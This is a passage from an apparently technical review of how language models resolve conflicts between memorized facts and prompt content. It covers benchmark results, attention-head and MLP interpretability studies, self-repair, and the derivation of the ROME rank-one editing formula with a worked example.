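In Wang's regression, larger models are associated with less interference, whereas *Memory vs. Context?* found that larger models give memorized answers more often. Both results could hold for the same models. As an invented example, suppose a conflict lowers the prompted answer's margin over the memorized one from 5 nats to 2 in a small model, and from 1 nat to −1 in a large model. The large model's margin falls by less (2 nats rather than 3), but only the large model gives the memorized answer.

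Part of the disagreement disappears on closer inspection. Wang's study includes two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, both with and without instruction tuning:

| Model pair | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base, 1.5 and 7 billion weights | 2.31 nats | 2.71 nats |
| Gemma 2 base, 2 and 9 billion weights | 1.67 nats | 2.33 nats |
| Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned, same sizes | 2.58 nats | 1.72 nats |
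| Gemma 2 instruction-tuned, same sizes | 2.56 nats | 1.31 nats |

Interference grew with size in the base models, as the results on capitals would suggest, and shrank only in the instruction-tuned pairs. Larger instruction-tuned models may be better at following an explicit definition, which a false statement about Poland does not provide, but two pairs are too few to establish this.

*That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) tested three Llama 3 models, with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion weights, and found that the effect of model size depended on the task. On questions about capitals and Olympic winners, larger models followed the prompt less. In the programming task, the researchers told each model that a function or operator it had used in its own solution was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The two larger models complied more often than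 the smallest, although all three mostly kept the old code.

Bae and colleagues recorded which source the response followed in both tasks, so measuring margins in one and winning answers in the other cannot explain this reversal. A model can repeat a false capital by copying a word, but it can avoid a function only if it knows another way to write the program. Greater size can therefore both strengthen the memorized answer and make the model better at acting on the prompt, and the task determines which effect matters more.

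### Conflict matters most when the task needs knowledge

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, varied the task while keeping the conflict the same. They tested Mistral-7B, two OLMo 2 models, two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-5.2 on questions for which sources give more than one acceptable answer. For each model, they kept the questions on which it consistently endorsed one answer, then supplied a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to boulders, the cause in the absurd passage was an alien dance party.

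Contradiction made little difference when the models only had to copy the sentence that answered the question, and some models did slightly better with the absurd passages. Contradiction mattered when the task required the models to use knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its own answers when it was instructed to answer only from the passage.

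GPT-5.2 also had trouble when told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. Under both instructions, then, the source the model was not supposed to use still affected its answers. This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for either the passage or learned associations.

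Sun and colleagues report in their summary that every model scored lower when the passage it had to answer from contradicted what it had learned. But in their detailed results, Mistral-7B scored higher with plausible contradictions (57.5%) than with agreeing passages (44.8%) when the instruction was worded neutrally. Each model also had its own set of questions, from 177 for the smaller OLMo model to 7,250 for GPT-5.2, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking the models.

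Such conflicts can also distort research, because many studies use a language model to grade answers. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades on 50 answers with those of two people. Agreement was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people and 0.90 between the two people, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a passage said toothache could be treated at home and recommended motor oil. The test answer repeated this advice and matched the reference answer, "yes", but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the treatment was dangerous.

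### Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

A prompt can conflict with training without stating anything false. For example, if it repeats a famous riddle with one detail changed, the learned association leads to the old solution, but the text requires a new one. This resembles the miniature Space Needle example, where a model has to notice one distinguishing word in an otherwise familiar sentence.

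*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested models and people on 30 riddles and a literal version of each. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because his horse is named Sunday. In the literal version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is the next day. Nine models answered both versions ten times each, and 100 people each answered three riddles and three literal versions.

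| | Real riddles | Literal versions |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.5 397B and DeepSeek V3.1. All nine did worse on the literal versions, where scores ranged from 34.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 86.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 90.8% of their errors on these versions, the models answered as if the question contained a trick.

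The best evidence that memorization caused these errors is a separate test in which Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to answer the literal version correctly. General difficulty with riddles would not produce opposite effects on the two versions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored high on the literal versions, so a model can memorize a riddle and still answer its changed version correctly.

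No model ran in a thinking mode, where it would have reasoned at length before answering. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how these models perform when they reason first, or of how newer models perform.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including some that reason before answering, on 149 variations they wrote on 25 well-known puzzles. In one of the original puzzles, a condemned man should choose the room of lions that have not eaten for three years, because the lions would be dead. In a variation, the lions have gone only three days without food, but one model still chose that room, saying that they would be dead or too weak to attack.

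Human graders marked 59.7% of OpenAI o3's answers to the variations correct, compared with 29.5% for GPT-4o, 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 48.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 46.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues pair o3 with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro with Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4 with 3.5 Sonnet to compare thinking with non-thinking. Thinking may not account for the whole difference in scores, because each pair consists of two different models. The five smaller open models scored 4.7 to 10.1 points higher with a prompt that prohibited memorized solutions and unstated assumptions and required the model to check its work.

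Some of the remaining errors may come from how the questions are worded. In one variation, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question asks for the probability that two of them collide. The intended answer is zero, because all the ants move clockwise. The models answered 75%, the solution to the original puzzle, in which each ant chooses its direction at random. One model wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". A person might also read the odd wording as a mistake.

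Ambiguity of this kind can account for much of a drop in accuracy. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) added a supposedly irrelevant detail to school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. A rerun in March 2026 produced similar drops with 945 newly written details, but many of these, such as an older price for the same item, could reasonably have affected the calculation. On the 117 problems whose added detail GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant, accuracy fell by at most 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the drops were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The original study also tested GPT-4o, so newer models do not explain the smaller drop. GPT-5.5's filtering was uncertain, though, because a second model judging the same details would have kept 36% of them instead of 12%.

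The literal riddles are open to the same objection, since "How is this possible?" suggests that something needs explaining. But people answered 80.5% of the same questions correctly, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the models' errors. People did have one advantage, because they answered both kinds of question in one sitting and could notice that some had no trick, whereas the models received each question on its own.

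## Evidence from inside the network: which pathways carry a learned answer

Researchers study how a network produces an answer, whether memorized or taken from the prompt, by altering its internal states during a run and recording how the answer changes. They may use activation patching, delete a component's output, or stop attention heads from copying information between two positions. The models in these studies have at most 20 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

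### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the internal states that matter when a model recalls a fact. The method compares three runs of the model on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of the model's token vectors, so the network loses much of the information about which subject the prompt names.
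3. The restoration run repeats the corrupted run, except that the experimenter replaces the state at one layer and one token position with the state saved from the clean run. Later layers then compute as usual.

If *P* is the probability of the correct answer in each run, then

total effect = *P*(clean) − *P*(corrupted)

indirect effect = *P*(restored) − *P*(corrupted)

The total effect measures how much the noise costs, and the indirect effect measures how much of that loss a single state recovers.

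Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The probability of the correct token averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. States at the last token of the prompt had large indirect effects in the final layers, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. The new finding was a second group of influential states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the example). Their effect peaked at layer 15 of 48, where restoring one state recovered an average of 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. An appendix to the paper seems to report the same peak as a smaller rise, to 15.0%, or about 6.5 points.

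They then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. At the subject's last token, the indirect effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 points for attention. Restoring one layer's output usually had a negligible effect, so each figure comes from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once. The comparison therefore points to a group of MLP layers rather than a single layer.

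A further test gives better evidence that these MLP layers are necessary. The experimenters restored a clean state at the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference.

The traces looked similar in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, but some cases differed from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive state was at "Windows" rather than at the last word of the name.

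### Restoring a state does not locate the fact

A large indirect effect shows that restoring one state in a damaged run was enough to recover part of the answer. This does not prove that the weights of the state's layer store the fact, because the residual stream accumulates the output of every layer. Restoring it at layer 15 therefore restores the output of all layers up to that point.

Bringing back a prediction by restoring a layer's state does not show that the layer stores the fact. For example, restoring the last layer's state at the last token brings back the original prediction completely for any fact, because the model computes its output from that state.

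The result is also ambiguous because the noise hides which subject the prompt names. Restoring a clean state at "Needle" might help only by identifying the subject again, leaving later layers to retrieve the city. This probably happens with states from the lowest layers, because they had little effect without the MLP layers that follow.

Meng and colleagues conjecture that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. Tracing alone cannot test this, or show that those layers store facts at all, because it changes the activations but not the weights.

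### How the answer reaches the last token

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information moves through the network during recall. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They describe recall in three steps, which the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" can illustrate.

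First, the vector at "Music" gains information about many things connected with the company as it passes through the early and middle layers. Geva and colleagues measured this by converting the vector at each layer into scores for vocabulary tokens and checking what share of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share approached 50% in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Deleting ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's position reduced the share by about 88%, while deleting attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

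Second, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position. Blocking attention between that position and the words that express the relation, over nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention between the last position and the subject reduced it by up to 60%, but at later layers, so information about the relation arrives first.

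Third, attention heads extract the one attribute that matches the relation. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the final answer already ranked first when the output of at least one attention layer at the last position was converted into vocabulary scores, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens scored from the subject's vector. The heads were therefore selecting "Apple" from many associated words rather than copying the top-ranked one.

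Some of these heads seem to hold facts in their own weights. For 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights map a token of the subject's name to the answer. In GPT-2 XL these mappings involved 150 heads. The test is approximate because it applies each head to a token's starting vector, which earlier layers would have changed in a real run. Even so, the result is evidence that facts are not stored only in MLP layers.

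The account fits earlier work on memorized phrases. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 and BERT models on 814 idioms such as "crying over spilt milk", where only memory supplies the last word. In the larger GPT-2 model, the correct word ranked first by about layer 20, while its probability was still below 0.1. Later layers raised the probability, which ended above 0.6 in every model. The same two phases appeared for facts that the models completed correctly. Disabling MLP neurons in early layers, but not in upper layers, damaged recall of the idioms.

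### Heads that favour memory or the prompt

When a prompt contains a false answer, some attention heads can copy that answer forward while others extract the memorized one. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for both kinds of head using their prompts about capital cities. They calculated how much each head's output directly pushed the final scores towards "Warsaw" or "London".

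The researchers picked two of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, one that favoured the memorized capital and one that favoured the capital in the prompt. They then multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7, so that it pushed against the memorized answer. Across all 62,992 prompts, the model gave the prompt's answer 88% of the time and the memorized answer 4% of the time. This shows that changing one head is enough to control the outcome on this task, but not that the head normally decides it.

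Making the model favour the memorized answer was harder. The memory head also appeared to specialize in geographical information, and Yu and colleagues caution that its mechanism may not generalize well.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found that deleting attention heads could shift a model toward either memorized answers or answers given in the prompt. They identified memory heads and context heads in the later layers, then tested deletion on eight models with 1.3 billion to 13 billion weights. On capital cities, deleting context heads raised the average rate of memorized answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Deleting memory heads raised the rate of prompt-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

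They also gave GPT-2 XL two sentences, one with a country's true capital and one with a false one. The model chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention showed that it was now copying the true capital from the prompt instead of extracting it from the country's name. So an answer that agrees with the model's memory may not come through the pathway the model uses when it has only memory to rely on.

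Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied the same conflict with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They attributed the outcome to a few attention heads that mostly raised or lowered the score of the copied answer ("Google") and left recall of "Apple" largely unchanged. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and found that on almost half of the original 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small did not favour the true answer even without the false sentence. After removing such prompts, they reproduced the main findings about heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

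The results held up less well elsewhere. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head strongly favoured the copied answer, but support for the true answer came from many heads. In GPT-2 small, changing the attention of the chosen heads had little effect for subjects that were rare in the original dataset. Neither the original results nor the new ones for Pythia-6.9B supported the claim that factual information is strongest at the subject's position.

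Wording mattered here too, but in the opposite direction from the prompt experiments. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated statement with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the score of the false answer fell markedly. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Qwen3-14B followed the false sentence far more often when the prompt ended with a question. The models and surrounding text differ, so neither result establishes a general effect of questions. Both fit the view that repeating a sentence can trigger copying that different wording does not.

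### One head can support both answers

The terms "memory head" and "context head" suggest that each head has a fixed role. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* by deleting heads in Gemma-2B when the prompt contradicted the model's learned answer about a capital city. The prompt gave a false capital either in a single sentence or in a coherent passage supporting it. The table shows how deleting each of four heads changed the probability of the prompt's answer.

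| Head (layer, number) | Single false sentence | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Deleting any of these four heads made the prompt's answer more likely when the prompt contained a single false sentence, so all four qualified as memory heads. When the prompt contained the passage instead, deleting the last two made the prompt's answer less likely and the memorized answer more likely, by 0.09 and 0.07, so those two qualified as context heads.

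Li and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that the same head carries both memorized information and information from the prompt. A head can do this because its output depends on the vectors that reach it as well as on its weights, and a longer passage changes those vectors.

This result matches the prompt experiments, where a passage elaborating the false claim made the prompt's answer more common in all 31 models. Inside the network, the longer passage strengthens support for the prompt's answer and also changes which heads support which answer.

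Interventions that worked individually did not always work together. With the coherent passage, the memorized answer had a probability of 0.03. Deleting the most helpful head raised it to 0.12 and deleting the top three raised it to 0.24, but deleting the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Deleting heads also harmed ordinary recall. In one model that Li and colleagues tested, the method of Jin and colleagues reduced average accuracy on prompts with no conflict from 78.1% to 61.2%.

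Li and colleagues' own method runs the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of heads that help under every type of conflict, and the second adds scaled copies of them. This avoids one source of interference, because changing an early head cannot distort the saved output of a later one.

### How a date selects among several learned facts

Many prompts determine which of several learned facts applies, rather than contradicting one. For example, the right answer to which club Cristiano Ronaldo played for is Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how a year in the prompt changes the answer. They used four models with 7 billion or 8 billion weights (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Ministral and a DeepSeek model built on Llama). They included a fact only if the model answered correctly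 for at least two years that had different answers.

In the prompt "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", information about the year reaches the last position by two routes. In the first, it enters the vectors for Ronaldo's name in the early and middle layers, and attention heads later copy the result to the last position. In the second, attention heads from the middle layers onward copy information about the year straight to the last position, where MLP layers turn it into a preference for "Juventus".

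To test the route through the name, they copied the state at the name's last token from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another. This raised the score of the first year's answer, lowered the score of the second year's, and barely changed the scores of other years' answers. A general "2010" signal estimated from other people's names produced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of what the state carried was specific to the person.

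Niwa and colleagues then identified the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most when the relation changed. Removing what these heads copied from the subject's last token changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, depending on the model. Removing equally large contributions from randomly chosen heads changed it in only 8% to 12%.

For the direct route, they added one year's attention signal to a run with a different year. This recovered 37% to 49% of the difference in margin between the two prompts. When they froze the MLP outputs at the last position, it recovered at most about 1%. The signal from the year therefore favours a particular team only after the MLP layers have processed it.

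In the most informative test, Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year from every later position except the subject, the last position, or both. If the routes through these two positions work independently, their separate gains should add up to the gain with both open. The sum was within 5% of the joint gain in three models and 7% below it in the fourth. The two routes together accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's full effect, so some information also travelled through other positions.

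Among prompts that gained from at least one route, 73% to 82% gained from both. The route through the subject supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain for political offices, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams. These figures apply to English prompts that begin with the year. If the year came after the subject's name, the subject's vectors could not contain it, because attention heads copy information only to later positions.

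### When an image contradicts what the model learned

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so an image can take the place of the false sentence. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used 469 images of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry. They asked five models either what colour the object in the image was or what colour that kind of object usually is. The models had 3 billion to 10 billion weights and came from the Qwen-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families.

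When asked about usual colours, the models scored 91.7% to 95.7% if the image showed the real colour. They scored 17.7% to 55.7% if the image was recoloured, mostly because they reported the colour in the image. When they were asked which colour the image showed, recolouring lowered their accuracy by at most 7.3 points.

To find the components responsible, Lietzow and colleagues kept the recoloured image fixed and copied internal states between the runs on the two questions. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of attention heads had strong effects, and most of these were in the second half of the network. Deleting the heads that helped produce the appropriate answer changed 68% to 96% of responses based on learned knowledge, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of those based on the image. These models therefore answer from the image by default, and a small set of heads has to override that answer for them to give the learned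 one.

Some of these heads route information, and others act on the answer directly. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the routing heads shifted attention away from the image when the question was about usual colours. In PaliGemma, they kept attending to the image but received different information from it. A few late heads in every model then directly raised or lowered the scores of the colour words.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The analysis included only images for which a model answered both questions correctly, fewer than a fifth of them for the smallest Qwen-VL model. And because the two runs differed only in the question, some heads may respond to the difference between "here" and "usually" rather than to the conflict itself. When Lietzow and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed the image, deleting the heads identified this way changed up to 40.6% of the answers based on the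 image. That is less than 68%, but it suggests that the default also depends on particular heads.

The result extends beyond colours. On a second set of images, which included a snowplough clearing sand, deleting the heads changed between 38.1% and 59.3% of answers based on learned knowledge, depending on the model, and between 3.7% and 14.3% of those based on the image. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five models, but each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples.

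Text models behave similarly. In the prompt experiments, a single false sentence usually overrode the memorized answer, and GPT-5.2 often failed to ignore a plausible false passage when told to. Yu and colleagues found it easier to suppress memorized answers than to promote them. But when Jin and colleagues deleted heads, text models shifted almost as far toward memorized answers as away from them, so the asymmetry may depend on the task or on how researchers choose the heads.

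### Self-repair

Deleting a component can understate its importance, because later components can compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed this compensation in a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's score while everything else stays the same. The total effect is the change in the score when the experimenter removes that output and lets the later layers respond.

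The total effect of removing a layer was usually smaller than its direct effect, even though removal should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, after the experimenters removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Deleting a layer that added 1.0 to the score would therefore lower the score by only about 0.3, which would understate the layer's importance.

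Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads in several model families, on ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

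Part of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from normalization rather than from a backup component. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions become larger.

A small change after deletion is therefore weak evidence that a component was unimportant. A large change is better evidence but can also mislead. Jin, Li and Lietzow and their colleagues all replaced outputs with zeros, which can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing sometimes distorts the final rescaling enough to raise the score of the correct answer.

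Niwa and colleagues found two routes whose separate gains added up to about the same as their joint gain, or slightly less, so the routes do not appear to be backups for each other. If one took over whenever the other was missing, each would achieve most of the joint gain alone, and the separate gains would add up to much more.

### Is there a dominant pathway?

Ortu and colleagues aim to trace how one of several mechanisms "becomes dominant in the final prediction". In that sense, every prompt with a clear answer has a dominant mechanism, even if the winning answer leads by only 0.1 nats. On a stronger reading, learned answers generally use one main pathway, which contributes most of the lead and without which the model could not give the answer.

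The best candidate for carrying a learned answer is the pathway from the subject's last token through attention to the end of the prompt. Blocking it reduced the answer's probability by up to 60% in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than blocking the relation did. However, restoring ten MLP layers at that token recovered only 6.6 of the 18.6 points of probability that added noise had removed. When a year determined which team was correct, most of the year's influence reached the answer directly. When the true answer also appeared in the prompt, GPT-2 XL copied it from there.

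The case for a dominant pathway is weaker still at the level of single heads. One head could control which capital city Pythia-1.4B named, but the memory heads in Gemma-2B changed roles when the input was a passage instead of a sentence. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports a similar lack of concentration for passages that models reproduce word for word. Deleting attention heads reduced this reproduction by 44% to 94% across three models, even when different criteria selected different sets of heads. If the passages had depended on a few critical heads, only deleting the sets that included them should have had this effect. The study did not examine MLP layers, which may carry the same passages independently.

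"Dominant pathway" is therefore a reasonable description of one model's behaviour on one kind of prompt, if the measure of dominance is clear. The evidence does not support the claim that a single pathway carries learned answers in general.

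## How one fact is written into the weights, and whether locating it helps

Patching an activation affects a single run of the model, so a lasting change has to go into the weights. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method of Meng and colleagues, makes such a change with a short formula. The formula's derivation shows why an edit to one fact disturbs others.

### An MLP matrix as a memory

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear function and multiplies it by a second matrix, *W*. Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a memory. The vector that enters it is a key, the vector that leaves it is a value, and looking something up takes one multiplication:

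value = *W* × key

In GPT-2 XL, a key is a list of 6,400 numbers and a value is a list of 1,600. When the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", the key at "Needle" represents the tower, and this layer adds the value to the residual stream at that position.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two readings of the keys and values in a layer. In the first, each neuron has its own key and value, so someone editing a fact looks for the few neurons that hold it. In the second, which is the reading behind ROME, a key is the whole pattern of activity across the layer, so there are infinitely many possible keys, and they all share the same matrix.

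Suppose *W* already stores many pairs, with their keys as the columns of a matrix *K* and their values as the columns of *V*. Meng and colleagues assume that *W* is the least-squares solution, the matrix that minimizes the sum of squared errors between *WK* and *V*. This is an idealization, since training adjusts *W* to predict tokens and nobody has a list of the pairs it stores. The editor needs a new matrix, *W*′, that returns a chosen value *v*∗ for a chosen key *k*∗ while keeping the squared error on the old pairs as small as possible.

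### Choosing the key and the value

To find *k*∗, ROME runs the model on the subject's name and records the key at the name's last token, the position that causal tracing suggested. The key varies with the text before the name, so ROME repeats this with about 20 short random texts, each placed before the name, and averages the keys. Without the random texts, ROME's overall score in one test fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

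The key cannot contain the relation if the name comes before it in the sentence. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model computes the vector at "Needle" without any information from the words that follow, so the same key is used for the tower's city, its height and its architect. The new value has to change the city without changing the other facts.

ROME finds *v*∗ by trial and improvement. It temporarily replaces the layer's output at "Needle" with a trial vector *z*, measures a loss and adjusts *z* by gradient descent for at most 20 steps. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The loss, with the first term averaged over the random texts, is

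loss(*z*) = −log *P*(Paris | prompt, *z*) + *D*(*z*)

The first term is small when "Paris" is probable. The second, *D*, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It compares the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" with and without *z*, so it penalizes a vector that changes the model's predictions about what the Space Needle is.

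The penalty does not always work. After an edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". Meng and colleagues call this essence drift.

### Inserting the pair

Since *W* is a least-squares solution, it satisfies

*WC* = *VK*ᵀ, where *C* = *KK*ᵀ

The symbol ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. The matrix *C* records how strongly the numbers in the stored keys vary together. To minimize the same squared error under the condition *W*′*k*∗ = *v*∗, Meng and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ that attaches a price to breaking the condition. The solution is the point where the slope of this expression with respect to *W*′ is zero:

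½‖*W*′*K* − *V*‖² − Λᵀ(*W*′*k*∗ − *v*∗)

Setting the slope to zero gives

*W*′*C* = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*∗ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for the old matrix removes *VK*ᵀ:

(*W*′ − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*∗ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of *C* gives the update:

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ

The condition *W*′*k*∗ = *v*∗ then determines Λ:

Λ = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer currently returns. The denominator is a single number that scales that difference.

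The stored values no longer appear, so the editor needs only *C*. Meng and colleagues estimated *C* once, using 100,000 keys that the model produced from Wikipedia text, and reused it for every edit.

The added matrix is "rank one", meaning it is the product of one column and one row. Although this makes it simple to describe, it can change every entry of the matrix it is added to. In GPT-2 XL, that is about 10 million weights, or 0.7% of the model.

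### An example to check by hand

Let the stored keys be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let *W* be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Writing a matrix as a list of its rows,

*C* = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

The edit should make the key (1, 0) return (0, 1). The steps are

*C*⁻¹*k*∗ = (2/3, −1/3)

(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗ = 2/3

Λ = ((0, 1) − (1, 0)) / (2/3) = (−1.5, 1.5)

*W*′ = [[0, 0.5], [1, 0.5]]

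| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), stored | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1), stored | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| (1, 2), not stored | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

The edit does what the editor asked, but it also changes the output for both of the other stored keys. For any key *k*, the output moves by

(*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) × (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k* / (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗

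The fraction measures how much *k* overlaps with the edited key. It is 1 for the edited key, −0.5 for (0, 1), 0.5 for (1, 1) and 0 for (1, 2), so the output for (1, 2) doesn't change. The edit changes the output for every key whose overlap isn't exactly zero, even if the two facts are unrelated.

Editing the key (1, 0) changes the output for (0, 1), even though the two are at right angles, because the third stored key, (1, 1), combines them. An update that left the output for (0, 1) unchanged would have moved the output for (1, 1) by the full (−1, 1). The formula moves both outputs half as far, which cuts their combined squared error from 2 to 1. So *C* spreads the error to minimize its total, but cannot eliminate it.

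In a language model, subjects of the same kind probably have overlapping keys. An edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris could therefore make it place other Seattle landmarks there too. Meng and colleagues expected this side effect and built a test for it.

The denominator of Λ carries a different risk, because a very small one makes the update very large. Benz and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it would locate China in Antarctica. The edit multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by about 50. The denominator and the size of the update were each about three orders of magnitude outside their usual range. "China" was a single token at the start of the prompt, a pattern earlier studies had linked to such collapses. Perplexity barely changed when the subject of the edit was "Sri Lanka", which has more than one token,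 or "Germany" in the middle of a prompt.

### Three scores and two datasets

Most studies of editing use three scores, which Meng and colleagues defined for their dataset CounterFact. One of its records moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow:

| Score | Example prompt | Counts as a success if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | "Glasgow" is more probable than "Ankara" |
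| Generalization | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | "Glasgow" is more probable than "Ankara" |
| Specificity | "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" | "Ankara" is more probable than "Glasgow" |

Each score is the percentage of prompts that succeed. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, an average that stays low if any one of them is low.

CounterFact contains 21,919 records. Each has one false statement to be written into the model, two paraphrases, and about ten prompts that test whether the edit also changes answers about other subjects. The old answer is true for those subjects, so the edit is most likely to spread to them. The statements are false so that the model is unlikely to assign them the higher probability before the edit. Even so, the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases, so some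 of the edits didn't have to overcome a learned fact.

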